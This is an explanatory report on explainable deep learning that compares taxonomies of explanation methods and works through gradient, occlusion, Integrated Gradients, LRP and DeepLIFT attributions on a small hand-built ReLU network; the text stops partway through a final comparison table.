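# Explainable deep learning: the three dimensions of explanation methods and why the field is hard to enter

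## What a neural network computes and what an explanation is asked to add

Explainable deep learning is the study of how to explain why a deep neural network gives the outputs it does. A neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as the pixels of a photograph, into an output, such as the label "bedroom", using many adjustable numbers. These numbers are set by a training procedure that learns from examples, not by a person. "Deep" means that the computation passes through many layers. Engineers can build a network that works well without knowing how it reaches a particular output, and hospitals, banks, insurers and police forces use such networks for decisions that a person is accountable for.

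The field is part of explainable AI (XAI) and overlaps with what other researchers call interpretability. In *Explainable Deep Learning: A Field Guide for the Uninitiated*, Ras, Xie and colleagues (2020) sorted the field's basic methods into three groups and warned newcomers that researchers disagree about what an explanation is. This report calls their survey the field guide.

### A network small enough to check by hand

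A network takes in a list of numbers, its inputs. For a photograph, these are the brightness values of the pixels; for a loan application, they might be the applicant's income, debts and age. Hidden units, also called neurons, sit between the inputs and the output. Each hidden unit multiplies every number it receives by a weight, adds the products and a constant (the bias), and passes the sum through a simple fixed function. A common choice is the rectified linear function, ReLU(a) = max(a, 0), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. This bend at zero makes it useful to have many layers, because without it a hundred layers would amount to one weighted sum.

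The following network has two inputs and one hidden unit:

`f = 1 - ReLU(1 - x1 - 2*x2)`

The hidden unit has weights of -1 and -2 and a bias of 1. The output multiplies the hidden unit's value by -1 and adds 1. From these five numbers, anyone can work out what the network does when each input is 0 or 1.

| x1 | x2 | `1 - x1 - 2*x2` | Hidden unit | Output f |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
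| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | -1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | -2 | 0 | 1 |

If 1 stands for "true" and 0 for "false", the output is true whenever at least one input is true. On these four inputs the network computes "x1 or x2".

The five numbers here were chosen by hand to keep the example simple. In practice, training sets them. It starts from random weights, runs the network on an example whose right answer is already known, and measures the error with a formula called the loss. Training then works out whether raising or lowering each weight slightly would reduce the loss, moves each weight a little in the better direction, and repeats this over a great many examples.

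The gradient gives the direction. For a function of several numbers, it lists how fast the result changes when each number changes slightly and the others stay fixed. Training uses the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights. Many explanation methods hold the weights fixed and take the gradient of the output with respect to the inputs. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes this gradient as a measure of how sensitive the output is to small changes in the input. At (0,0), raising x1 to 0.01 lifts the output of the small network from 0 to 0.01, while raising x2 to 0.01 lifts it to 0.02. The gradient there is (1, 2), so the output is twice as sensitive to x2 as to x1. The table of outputs doesn't show this difference, because either input on its own brings the output to 1.

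### Why the weights do not settle the matter

This network is defined by only five numbers, so knowing them is nearly the same as understanding it. The hidden unit computes how far x1 plus twice x2 falls short of 1, and the output is 1 minus that shortfall. This short rule replaces the arithmetic and covers every possible input.

Size makes a neural network very hard to explain. In October 2026 the French company Mistral released the weights of Mistral Large 4, a model with a trillion parameters (weights and biases together). Anyone with enough storage can download all of them, but reading them at one per second would take more than 31,000 years. A computer can do the multiplications quickly, but a log of them would only repeat the computation without explaining it.

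A decision tree is a chain of yes-or-no tests, and the path a case takes through them can serve as the reason for the result. *Explanation Methods in Deep Learning* (Ras, van Gerven and Haselager, 2018) contrasts this with a deep network, whose decisions nobody can explain just by following its steps, because millions of parameters interact in ways the designers could not predict. Deep networks also differ from ordinary software. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Dario Amodei, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, gives the example of a food-delivery app that lets customers tip the driver because a programmer wrote that function. He describes what researchers see inside a language model as "vast matrices of billions of numbers".

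Lillicrap and Kording (2019) make the point more carefully in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*. Fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, and practitioners understand those lines well. After training, they also have every weight and can inspect any intermediate value, yet they cannot say how the network tells a cat from a dog. Lillicrap and Kording argue that human understanding, at least so far, requires a compact description. Tic-tac-toe has such a description. There are 255,168 possible games, but a player who follows three rules will never lose. Nobody knows a comparably short way to judge a position in the board game Go. Networks that classify everyday photographs are hard to shrink below about 100,000 parameters, and even the shrunken versions are unreadable. Lillicrap and Kording suspect this is because the world is full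 of facts that follow from no general rule, such as that balloons are made of rubber or foil and that children and clowns tend to hold them.

Lillicrap and Kording's argument is strongest against the hope for a short description of a whole network that could also do the network's job. It is much weaker against explanations of single outputs. Someone who wants to know why a network labeled one photograph "cat" does not need to know everything it has learned about balloons. They also leave open the possibility that someone may find an intermediate language for describing trained networks.

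Researchers at the startup Goodfire now think that the networks' own neurons come close to being that language. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata (2026) estimates from preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B that roughly 90% of "neuron poles" (the positive and negative directions in which a neuron can fire, counted separately) have one main job, though the figure depends on what counts as a single job. Researchers disagreed about the essay. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarised a report in MIT Technology Review, Chris Potts of Stanford University considered it little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of how a leading model works.

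Measurements followed in November 2026, when Tigges, Kowal and colleagues had AI agents write short descriptions of neurons in a related model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B (*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*). Given only a description, a second model could tell passages that made the neuron fire from random text with 95% accuracy. This is real evidence against the view that single neurons can't be interpreted, although it comes from the same company as the essay, and the researchers acknowledge that some neurons have several unrelated roles. Someone asking about one particular output would still have to use the descriptions, however good, to work out what happened in that case.

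### What people want to know

People who ask "Why this output?" may want quite different things. Often they want to know which part of the input mattered. For example, if a phone labels a photo "bedroom", its owner may wonder whether the bed or the curtains led to that label. In a similar case in the field guide, if the pixels that show the bed get high scores, the label probably depends heavily on the bed. Scoring parts of the input this way is called feature attribution. A feature is any single piece of the input, such as a pixel, a word or an applicant's income.

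Component attribution scores a network's internal parts, such as neurons or whole layers, instead of its inputs, to show which parts produced an answer. Suppose a chatbot is asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, and it answers "Austin". Amodei describes how researchers traced an answer of this kind through a language model. Internal activity representing "Dallas" triggered activity representing "Texas", which together with "capital" led to "Austin". A model that had only memorised a link between Dallas and Austin could give the same answer, and scores for the words of the question might not reveal the difference.

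The problem can also lie in the training examples. Suppose a mail filter keeps sending a bank's genuine letters to the junk folder. The filter may have no internal fault, but may have learned from a few hundred such letters that somebody marked as spam before training began. Data attribution scores each training example by its influence on an output, and one of its uses is finding wrongly labelled examples. Zhang and colleagues show that all these scores have a common form. A function takes the output f(x) and distributes scores over the features of x, the network's components or the training examples, and many of the techniques for computing the scores carry over from one case to another.

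Someone who was refused a mortgage may care little about scores and want to know what would have changed the result, such as a slightly higher income or a smaller loan. An answer to that question is a counterfactual explanation, because it describes a case that did not occur.

The small network shows that answering one of these requests may not answer another. At (1,1) the output is 1, and it falls only if both inputs are set to 0. It is therefore clear what would have changed the result, at least if the inputs can only be 0 or 1, but it is not clear which input mattered. One could say that neither did, since setting either one alone to 0 makes no difference, or that both mattered equally, or that x2 mattered more because its weight is larger. Explanation methods differ in which of these answers they give, so (1,1) is a useful test case.

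### Who asks

Which explanation is useful depends on who needs it. Ras, van Gerven and Haselager use a self-driving car as an example. The engineer who builds the network that recognises objects on the road wants explanations that help with debugging. The developer who combines that network with a system that plans the car's movements needs to know how the network behaves in different situations. The manufacturer wants to know whether the network is to blame when something goes wrong, and the buyer wants to know why the car doesn't do what the advertisement promised. Pedestrians whose images the car records never chose to deal with the network, and their concerns are mostly ethical. Governments have to write rules for such cars, and insurers have to price the risks.

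The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, enforceable since May 2018, already entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" when an organisation uses their personal data for automated decisions. In some uses, networks can't be used at all because their decisions can't be explained, and Amodei gives mortgage assessments as an example. Scientists want explanations for a different reason. Networks have become good at predicting DNA and protein sequences, but biologists learn little from a correct prediction if nobody can identify the pattern it is based on.

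The standard explanation, a list of the features that contributed most to a prediction, may not answer the questions of experts in other professions, such as doctors. For *Questioning the AI*, Liao, Gruen and Miller (2020) interviewed 20 designers of AI products at IBM, compiled a bank of questions that users ask, and matched the questions to existing methods. The questions include "why", "why not", "what if" and "how to be that" (what would have to change for the result to be different). A feature list answers "why" but not "how to be that". Liao and colleagues also doubt that a doctor learns much when a model predicts flu and lists sneezing and headache as the contributing symptoms. Their doubt seems fair, since doctors already know that these symptoms can indicate flu.

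### From expert systems to deep learning

People wanted AI that could explain its results long before deep learning. *A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Schwalbe and Finzel, 2021) traces the idea to 1958, when John McCarthy described systems that would be transparent by design. In the 1970s and 1980s engineers built expert systems, programs that applied rules written by people. MYCIN, a research prototype for diagnosing blood infections, could list the rules behind a diagnosis. Such traces showed why and how a system reached its result, but *Foundations of Explainable Knowledge-Enabled Systems* (2020) notes that they typically took no account of who was reading them. Expert systems lost favour in the 1990s, largely because much expert knowledge is implicit and hard to write down as rules. A smaller group of researchers had been working on explanations for neural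 networks since the late 1980s, mostly by trying to extract rules from them. According to *Flexible and Context-Specific AI Explainability* (2020), interest returned on a large scale around 2016, partly because deep learning researchers needed tools to explain the results of networks with many layers and partly because industry wanted to put AI into safety-critical products. New methods then appeared so quickly that by 2020 Ras, Xie and colleagues described the existing surveys of explainable AI as "countless" and proposed a simpler way to sort the field's foundational methods.

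## Three families and three axes for sorting explanation methods

Gabriëlle Ras and Marcel van Gerven of Radboud University wrote the field guide with Ning Xie of Amazon and Derek Doran of the company Tenet3. It first appeared online in 2020, and the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* published the final version in January 2022. It is for people who work in AI, or study a subject that deep learning is changing, but are new to explanation methods. Ras and colleagues warned in the 2020 abstract that the field's "plethora of orthogonal directions" might intimidate these readers. They dropped that warning from the 2022 abstract and kept only the complaint about competing definitions.

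Ras and colleagues cover only the methods they call foundational, which are those that practitioners use often or that introduced an idea later work builds on. They arrange these methods in "a simple three-dimensional space" whose dimensions are visualisation, distillation and intrinsic methods. It is doubtful whether these are really dimensions, and it is easier to start by treating them as three families, each with two branches.

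Visualisation methods mark the parts of an input that strongly influence the output. For a photograph, the result is usually a heatmap, a layer of colour over the picture that shows which regions scored highest for influence. Backpropagation methods compute the scores by passing a signal from the output back through the network to the input. Perturbation methods alter or cover part of the input and measure how much the output changes.

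Distillation methods train a second, simpler model to imitate the network, and people then interpret that model instead of the network. A local approximation imitates the network only for inputs close to the one being explained. A model translation, such as a decision tree, imitates it across a whole dataset.

Intrinsic methods build the explanation into the network. Some use attention, which gives each piece of the input, such as each word of a sentence, a weight that can be displayed. Others use joint training, in which the network learns its main task along with a second one, such as writing a sentence that justifies the label it gives to a picture.

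The small network `f = 1 - ReLU(1 - x1 - 2*x2)` outputs 1 at (1,1). A visualisation method would return a score for x1 and a score for x2. A distillation method might return the rule "x1 or x2". An intrinsic method could not explain this network, because someone would first have to replace it with one that outputs a reason along with the 1.

The field guide also has lookup tables with 64 entries: 20 for visualisation, 15 for distillation and 29 for intrinsic methods. They list the kinds of data, problem and network for which researchers demonstrated each method, so someone who classifies images with a particular network can look for matching rows. Ras and colleagues offer the tables because practitioners can't choose a method from the families alone. The choice depends on too many other things, including the form of explanation they want.

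### Stage, scope and access

Most other surveys describe a method by a few separate properties. *GFGE* (2026), a proposal for unifying explanation methods, lists the usual ones: whether a method is intrinsic or post-hoc, local or global in scope, and model-specific or model-agnostic. All three distinctions have borderline cases.

A post-hoc method explains a network after training and leaves it unchanged, whereas an intrinsic explanation is part of the model's own computation. Innani, You and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology*, call this distinction the stage. Their review covers more than 100 studies of AI systems that analyse microscope images of tissue. Attention weights resemble an intrinsic explanation because the network computes them while producing its output, but they do not necessarily reflect which parts of the input mattered.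 Innani and colleagues therefore put attention in "an intermediate position" and want researchers to check it as carefully as any post-hoc explanation.

Attention is also hard to classify because surveys sort methods by different criteria. The field guide lists the transformer, a network design that relies on attention, among its intrinsic methods. *A Survey on Neural Network Interpretability* (Zhang, Tiňo and colleagues, 2020) instead divides methods into passive and active, and counts a method as active only if it changes the network or its training to make the network more interpretable. Reading the attention weights of an existing transformer changes nothing, so it would be a passive method by that definition.

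Scope is how much of a model's behaviour an explanation covers, from a single prediction (local) to the whole model (global). For the small network, "At (1,1), setting either input alone to 0 leaves the output at 1" is a local statement. If the inputs can only be 0 or 1, "The output is 1 unless both inputs are 0" is a global one. "Whenever x1 is 1, the output is 1" falls in between, because it covers two of the four possible inputs. The Anchors method produces rules of this kind, each of which holds for a group of similar inputs. Zhang, Tiňo and colleagues call such explanations semi-local and regard scope as a gradual transition rather than a hard division.

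SHAP, a popular method that divides a prediction among the input features, explains one case at a time, but Ras and colleagues point out that running it many times gives a picture of the whole model. Whether SHAP is local or global therefore depends partly on how people use it.

The remaining property is how much access to the model a method needs. A model-agnostic method needs only inputs and outputs, while a model-specific one uses something inside the model, such as its gradients or weights. Innani and colleagues call this the type, though "access" is clearer. A second small network shows why it matters:

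`g = 1 - ReLU(1 - x1 - x2)`

On the four inputs made of 0s and 1s, g gives the same outputs as f. A model-agnostic method that tries only those inputs must explain both networks the same way. A method that reads the weights can detect that x2 counts double in f but not in g.

In practice, methods differ in how much access to the model they need. According to the field guide's lookup tables, LIME, which fits a simple surrogate model around one input, works on any model. Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients between a baseline and the input, works on any deep network. Grad-CAM needs a convolutional network, a design common in image recognition, and its predecessor CAM needs one whose last layers have a particular arrangement.

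Some methods fit both descriptions. SHAP has a model-agnostic version and model-specific ones, as *From Features to Actions* (2026) notes. *ReasonX* (2026) presents a method for reasoning about decision trees, which makes it model-specific. But anyone can train a tree to imitate a black box and apply the method to that tree, so the paper calls it "conditionally" model-agnostic. The condition is that the tree imitates the black box well enough, since otherwise the answers apply only to the tree.

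Innani and colleagues describe stage, type and scope as independent, meaning that a method's position on one does not fix its position on the others. This is nearly right, but all three intrinsic methods among the 21 they classify are model-specific, as one would expect when the explanation is part of a particular model's computation. *GFGE* and *ReasonX* avoid this difficulty by applying the other two distinctions only to post-hoc methods. The field guide does mark one joint-training method as "model agnostic", but there the phrase means that the technique suits any kind of model, and the model must still be trained in a special way. The three properties are useful as axes because most combinations occur, even if some are rare. In pathology, most methods are post-hoc, model-specific and local.

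### Other sets of three

Zhang, Tiňo and colleagues propose three dimensions of their own. Two are close to stage and scope: passive or active, and local to global. Their remaining dimension is the type of explanation, and it has four values:

- examples, such as a training image that resembles the input;
- attribution, which gives credit or blame to features;
- hidden semantics, which means working out what a neuron or layer responds to;
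- rules of the form "if P, then Q".

Each type can be local or global. A local attribution might be a heatmap for one photograph of a zebra, while a global one might measure how sensitive the label "zebra" is to stripes in general. A local explanation by example might be a training image whose removal would greatly change the prediction. A global one might be a small set of typical cases, called prototypes, that the network learns and then uses to classify every input by similarity.

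The list runs from the least to the most "explanatory power". Zhang, Tiňo and colleagues argue that a rule is explicit, whereas someone looking at a heatmap has to supply the sentence "the model decided this because it focused on that part". The ranking follows from their definition, which says an explanation should ideally be a logical rule or something people can turn into one. It is weaker as a ranking of usefulness. An engineer who suspects that wrongly labelled emails have spoiled a spam filter needs to see those emails, and a rule would only describe the filter's faulty behaviour. An explicit explanation can also be hard to follow. Zhang, Tiňo and colleagues accept that their definition makes the Linux source code interpretable, though they admit that a developer might find it overwhelming.

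Two stages, four types and three degrees of scope (local, semi-local and global) make 24 combinations. Zhang, Tiňo and colleagues list methods for 14 of them. The 10 empty combinations include passive methods that explain a whole network by examples. They suggest that researchers try to fill these gaps. One would be easy to fill, because many methods that score inputs for the final output could also score them for a hidden neuron. But some combinations may be empty because nobody needs them, and the classification doesn't show which are worth filling.

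Zhang, Han and colleagues, a different team, sort attribution methods by target (features, training examples or components) and by technique (perturbation, gradients or linear approximation). The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff fairly among players, appears under all three targets. The players are input features in SHAP, training examples in Data Shapley, and neurons in Neuron Shapley. The three lines of work developed in separate research communities with separate vocabularies, so a newcomer could easily miss the resemblance.

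This scheme also suggests new methods. Researchers have used second-order gradients, which measure how the gradient changes, to attribute a model's behavior to features and training examples, but Zhang and Han's classification has no such method for components. What people find also depends on whether they study features, training examples or components. Zhang, Han and colleagues describe a case in which feature attribution gives no sign that a model relies on sensitive features, but component attribution finds neurons that encode a biased pattern.

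They acknowledge that some methods, such as nonlinear surrogates, fall outside their three techniques. They also discuss the objection that other surveys sort feature attribution into model-agnostic and model-specific methods. They answer that this distinction can't sort methods for all three targets, because a method that scores a model's components has to look inside the model. The answer is sound, and it shows another dependence between properties, since choosing components as the target determines what access the method needs.

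*Sparks of Explainability* (Fel, 2024), a doctoral thesis on image recognition, makes a similar division. It distinguishes methods that explain individual predictions, those that explain the model's internal mechanics, and those that explain through the training data. Networks that are interpretable by design go in the second group. Fel calls the groups "dimensions" and describes the classification as "simplistic" but useful for an introduction. The groups closely but not exactly match Zhang and Han's targets. For example, researchers traced the answer "Austin" through the inside of a language model. This work has a clear place in Zhang and Han's scheme because it attributes the answer to components. In Fel's scheme it could go under predictions, because it explains one answer, or under the model, because it follows the internal mechanics.

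### Whether the families are dimensions

The dimensions for sorting explanation methods should be independent, so that a method's value on one doesn't determine its value on another, just as a box's length doesn't determine its height. A dimension can have discrete values instead of a smooth scale. For example, the passive/active dimension has only two values, and both passive and active methods can be local or global.

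The field guide treats visualisation, distillation and intrinsic methods as alternatives. Its diagram is a tree in which each method sits on one branch, so a method placed under distillation can't belong to either of the other two families. There is also no scale within a family on which one method could be more of a distillation than another. The three families are therefore three values of a single property, which one might call the approach, and not three dimensions.

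Even as alternatives, the three families overlap because their definitions use different criteria. Visualisation refers to the form of the result, usually a heatmap. Distillation refers to how the method works, by training a second model, and intrinsic refers to the stage at which the explanation comes in. A method can easily fit two families. LIME trains a surrogate and can then highlight the regions of a picture that the surrogate relies on. Attention is part of the network, and researchers usually display its weights as a heatmap.

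Ras and colleagues partly recognise this problem. They note that distillation can look like occlusion, a perturbation method that covers parts of the input, and that LIME and SHAP both use occlusion. They separate the two by purpose. Occlusion is meant to produce a heatmap, while distillation is meant to capture the model's behaviour in a more general form. This difference is real, but it depends on the purpose of the method's inventor, which the user may not share. The branches are similarly uneven, because distillation is divided by scope, into local approximation and model translation, while visualisation is divided by technique.

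Zhang, Tiňo and colleagues made a related complaint about an earlier survey by Guidotti and colleagues, which listed decision trees and heatmaps alongside activation maximisation, a procedure that searches for an input that strongly activates a chosen neuron. A decision tree is a kind of explanation and activation maximisation is a way of producing an explanation, so the two are not alternatives.

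Neither the diagram nor the lookup tables in the field guide treat the three families as separate yes-or-no questions, which would make them true dimensions. The questions would be whether a method highlights parts of the input, whether it trains a surrogate, and whether its explanation is built into the network. LIME would score yes, yes, no, and attention would score yes, no, yes. Each method would have one of eight possible positions, and the overlaps between families would become useful information.

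The best defence of Ras and colleagues' categories is that they wanted a simple way into the subject. They say the categories reflect "distinct philosophies on eliciting and expressing an explanation" and help a reader understand which classes of methods researchers are investigating. This is a convincing reason for the grouping, because drawing on a picture, training an imitation and redesigning the network are very different jobs, and a beginner can remember them more easily than 24 combinations, 10 of which are empty. But it doesn't justify calling the categories dimensions, since a reader who takes "three-dimensional space" literally will look for a method's position on all three and find it on only one.

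### What each scheme leaves out

The missing methods are a bigger problem for a newcomer than the wrong word. The field guide's method tables leave out data attribution, which traces an output to training examples, and a reader could finish the guide without learning that this is possible. Ras and colleagues do cite a well-known 2017 paper by Koh and Liang on influence functions, which estimate how a prediction would change if a training example were missing, but only in a later chapter, in a list of ways to analyse the influence of input features. None of the three families explicitly excludes data attribution, but it doesn't clearly fit any of them because it doesn't highlight the input, train an imitation or redesign the network.

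Methods that look inside a network are scattered. Activation maximisation is under visualisation, although Ras and colleagues say it does not lend itself to explaining individual predictions. Some methods that build graphs or causal models from a network's internal patterns are under distillation, and methods that tie internal activity to human concepts during training are under intrinsic methods. Two other techniques, TCAV and probes, are outside the three families, in a chapter on related topics. TCAV measures how much a concept such as "striped" affects a class of predictions, and a probe is a small model that tests what information a layer contains. Zhang and Han would put most work that assigns credit to a network's internal parts under one heading.

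Their scheme also has gaps, because it covers only methods that assign scores. It leaves out networks designed to produce their own explanations and rules extracted from a whole network. The table compares the schemes.

| Scheme | Sorts methods by | Easy to see | Hard to see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ras and colleagues | Approach: visualisation, distillation, intrinsic | What kind of work an explanation requires | Data attribution; what methods for internal parts have in common |
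| Zhang, Tiňo and colleagues | Passive or active; type of explanation; scope | Combinations that nobody has tried | How much access a method needs |
| Zhang, Han and colleagues | What gets the credit, crossed with technique | One technique at work on different targets | Self-explaining networks; extracted rules |
| Fel | Predictions, model, data | Which part of the system a question concerns | Where to put the internal causes of a single output |
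| Innani and colleagues | Stage, type, scope | What a user needs in order to apply a method | What the explanation consists of |

Innani and colleagues address the gap in the last row by sorting methods both along the three axes and into five families: backpropagation-based, perturbation-based, feature-based, concept-based and example-based. Grad-CAM belongs to the backpropagation family and is also post-hoc, model-specific and local. The axes give practical information that a family name doesn't. For instance, a hospital that buys a closed commercial product can't inspect its weights or gradients, so it needs a model-agnostic method. *Bridging Human and Model Attention* (2026), a study that compares image models with human gaze, combines everything into one list of five properties: when a method applies, its scope, the access it needs, what it returns and how it computes the result.

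Separating families from axes removes the confusion about dimensions, but the families are still untidy. Innani's team include attention in the backpropagation family "for organisational convenience", although a network produces attention weights during the forward pass, without backpropagation.

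## Crediting the input: gradients, relevance and occlusion

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) defines feature attribution for a network F, an input x = (x1, ..., xn) and a baseline b, a second input that represents the absence of any signal. For a photograph, the baseline is often an all-black image. The attribution is a vector (a1, ..., an), where a_i is the contribution of x_i to the output F(x) relative to b.

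Some methods that people call attribution measure sensitivity, which is how much the output would change if a feature changed slightly, rather than how much the feature contributed to the output. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, explain the difference with two investments. A model predicts an investor's capital in ten years as `C = 1.05*x1 + 10*x2`. The output is far more sensitive to x2, so an extra dollar should go there. But if the investor has put $100,000 into x1 and only $1,000 into x2, the final capital is $115,000, of which x1 contributed $105,000 and x2 only $10,000. Ranking the features by contribution therefore reverses their order, and both rankings are correct. Ancona and colleagues call sensitivity "local" and contribution "global" attribution, which can confuse a newcomer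 because both describe a single input.

### Gradients

The simplest measure of sensitivity is the gradient of the output with respect to the inputs:

`s_i = df/dx_i`

A saliency map shows the absolute value of this number for every pixel. The brightest pixels are those where a small change would move the output most. Because the absolute value drops the sign, the map doesn't distinguish evidence for a label from evidence against it.

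Backpropagation computes the gradient by running the network forwards on the input, then working backwards from the output, multiplying the slopes of each layer. Training also uses backpropagation, which may be why Ras and colleagues describe these methods as using signals that pass through the network "during network training". That phrase is a mistake, because the methods explain a network that has already been trained.

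In the small network `f = 1 - ReLU(1 - x1 - 2*x2)`, the hidden unit receives -2 at the input (1,1). ReLU turns this into 0, and a slight change to either input leaves it at 0, so the gradient of `f` is (0, 0).

Multiplying each slope by the feature's value turns a sensitivity into a rough contribution:

`a_i = x_i * df/dx_i`

For the investments, this gives exactly $105,000 and $10,000. For the small network at (1, 1), it still gives (0, 0) because the slopes are zero. The scores can also jump between nearby inputs. At (0.33, 0.33), the output is 0.99 and the scores are (0.33, 0.66), but at (0.34, 0.34), the output is 1 and both scores are 0.

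Two older variants, deconvolution and guided backpropagation, change how the backward signal passes through a ReLU. An ordinary gradient stops at any unit that was off during the forward run. Deconvolution instead stops any negative signal, and guided backpropagation stops the signal in both cases. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) points out that the resulting heatmaps can miss features that count against an output. In the small network, the hidden unit feeds the output with a weight of -1, so the signal reaching it is always negative. Both variants therefore score x1 and x2 at zero for every input, including (0,0), where the true gradient is (1, 2).

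### Occlusion, saturation and redundancy

Occlusion, the perturbation method that covers parts of the input, needs no gradients. Each score is the difference between two outputs:

`a_i = f(x) - f(x with x_i set to its baseline value)`

In the original version for images, Zeiler and Fergus moved a grey patch across a picture and plotted the probability of the correct label for each position. The procedure works on any model, but every patch requires another run of the model, and Ancona and colleagues mention a related method that can take hours for one image. Patch size also matters. In an example from Ancona and colleagues, only the larger patches picked out the main subject.

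At (1,1), setting either input alone to 0 changes nothing, so occlusion gives (0, 0). The gradient gives the same result, but for a different reason.

The gradient fails because of saturation, where the output has levelled off and small changes to the input no longer affect it. Sundararajan and colleagues show this with the one-input network `1 - ReLU(1 - x)`. At x = 2 its gradient is 0, although the output has risen from 0 to 1 since x = 0. Occlusion handles this case correctly because replacing 2 with 0 lowers the output by 1.

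Occlusion fails at (1,1) because the inputs are redundant. Either one is enough on its own, so only removing both lowers the output. Similarly, a photograph of two dogs may keep the label "dog" when a patch covers just one of them.

No pair of scores can fully describe this situation, because one number per feature cannot record how features interact. Ancona and colleagues define a property called sensitivity-n, which holds if the scores of any n features add up to the change in output from removing those features together. At (1,1), sensitivity-1 requires both scores to be 0, while sensitivity-2 requires them to add up to 1. The same conflict arises in larger networks, and Ancona and colleagues prove that none of the five methods they compare can satisfy the property for every n unless the model behaves linearly.

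### Integrated Gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues deal with saturation by looking at the whole route from the baseline to the input. Their method, Integrated Gradients, averages the gradient along a straight line between the two and multiplies it by the distance each feature has moved:

`a_i = (x_i - b_i) * average of df/dx_i on the line from b to x`

Suppose the small network has input (1,1) and baseline (0,0). A fraction t of the way along the line from the baseline to the input, the input is (t, t) and the hidden unit receives 1 - 3t. This is positive until t reaches 1/3, and the gradient there is (1, 2). After that, the unit is off and the gradient is (0, 0). The average gradient over the whole line is (1/3, 2/3). Each input changes by 1, so these averages are also the scores. They add up to 1, which is the increase in the output.

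For the second small network from earlier, `g = 1 - ReLU(1 - x1 - x2)`, the gradient is (1, 1) for the first half of the line and zero afterwards, so Integrated Gradients returns (1/2, 1/2). It therefore gives f and g different scores.

In practice a computer adds up gradients at separate points on the line. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually bring the total within 5% of the correct value, and they advise developers to check the sum. The check matters in the small network, where only six of 20 points lie on the sloping part, so the scores are (0.3, 0.6) and add up to 0.9. With 300 points the sum is 0.99.

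The scores have helped people find faults in models. In a model that sorts questions by answer type, Integrated Gradients showed that the word "charles" counted as a sign of a yes-or-no question. In a network that predicts the activity of molecules, atoms with different neighbours received identical scores. Sundararajan and colleagues traced this to a flaw in the network's design, which supports the explanation in a way that a plausible heatmap alone would not.

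### Relevance propagation and DeepLIFT

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) distributes the output itself. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, call the amount to distribute "relevance" and set it equal to the output. Each neuron j passes its relevance R_j down to the neurons that feed it, in proportion to what each one added to its sum:

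`R_(i<-j) = (x_i * w_ij / z_j) * R_j`

Here w_ij is the weight between the two neurons, and z_j is the full sum at neuron j, including the bias. A neuron's relevance is the total it receives from above. Relevance should be conserved, meaning that every layer has the same total. Bach and colleagues stress that conservation alone allows many rules, some of them meaningless. One common version of the rule adds a small number, epsilon, to the denominator so that the scores don't become very large when z_j is close to zero. Another treats positive and negative contributions separately.

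At (1,1) the small network's output of 1 comes entirely from the output's bias, because the hidden unit is at 0. The bias therefore receives all the relevance, and the inputs get (0, 0). Bach and colleagues allow users to pass the bias's share on to the inputs. If each neuron divides it equally among its inputs, the inputs get (1/4, 3/4) instead. Whether the inputs get any credit here depends on how the bias is handled, which few readers of a heatmap would think to ask about.

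Ancona and colleagues prove that the epsilon version of LRP equals gradient times input in any network whose only nonlinearities are ReLUs, as long as epsilon is negligible, even though LRP looks very different from a gradient method. They found that epsilon-LRP failed to produce meaningful scores with some other activation functions, such as the sigmoid.

Shrikumar and colleagues proposed DeepLIFT, which also works backwards but compares every neuron with its value at the baseline, which they call the reference. Its Rescale rule replaces the slope at each bend with a ratio:

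`multiplier = change in the unit's output / change in the unit's input`

In the small network, moving from (0,0) to (1,1) changes the hidden unit's input from 1 to -2, a change of -3. The unit's output falls from 1 to 0, a change of -1, so the multiplier is 1/3. x1 contributed -1 of the change in input, and x2 contributed -2. Multiplying these contributions by 1/3, and then by the output weight of -1, gives 1/3 for x1 and 2/3 for x2.

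DeepLIFT needs only one backward pass. Ancona and colleagues found that its scores usually agree closely with those of Integrated Gradients, except in networks that multiply signals together, where DeepLIFT's scores may no longer add up to the change in output.

Both methods have trouble when an output needs two features at once. For a network that returns the smaller of two numbers, with a baseline of zero, they give all the credit to the smaller number. Shrikumar and colleagues therefore added a second rule, RevealCancel, which handles positive and negative changes separately and gives each number half the credit. They tested it on artificial DNA sequences with two known patterns inserted, where one task was to recognise sequences that contained both. Integrated Gradients and the Rescale rule sometimes missed one of the patterns. Applying RevealCancel to one layer corrected this. The test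 is convincing because the researchers knew which patterns mattered, which is seldom the case with real data.

### Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM produces coarse heatmaps for convolutional networks, which process images with small filters. Each filter in the last convolutional layer produces a feature map, a grid that shows where in the picture the filter found its pattern. Grad-CAM works out how much each map matters for a label and adds the maps together:

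`w_k = average over the cells of map k of d(label score)/d(cell)`

`heatmap = ReLU(sum over k of w_k * map_k)`

The final ReLU keeps only the regions that count in favour of the label. Software then enlarges the grid to the size of the photograph. Because the original grid is much coarser than the photograph, the heatmap can locate a dog but not its whiskers. According to *Grad-CAM* (2016), the heatmaps helped untrained people tell a stronger network from a weaker one. A sharper version multiplies the heatmap by guided backpropagation, but Shrikumar and colleagues note that it misses negative signals, as guided backpropagation does.

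The small network has no convolutional layer, so Grad-CAM doesn't apply to it. The table compares the other main methods, with (0,0) as the baseline for those that need one.

| Method | Scores at (0.2, 0.2) | Scores at (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | (1, 2) | (0, 0) |
| Gradient times input | (0.2, 0.4) | (0, 0) |
| Occlusion, one input at a time | (0.2, 0.4) | (0, 0) |
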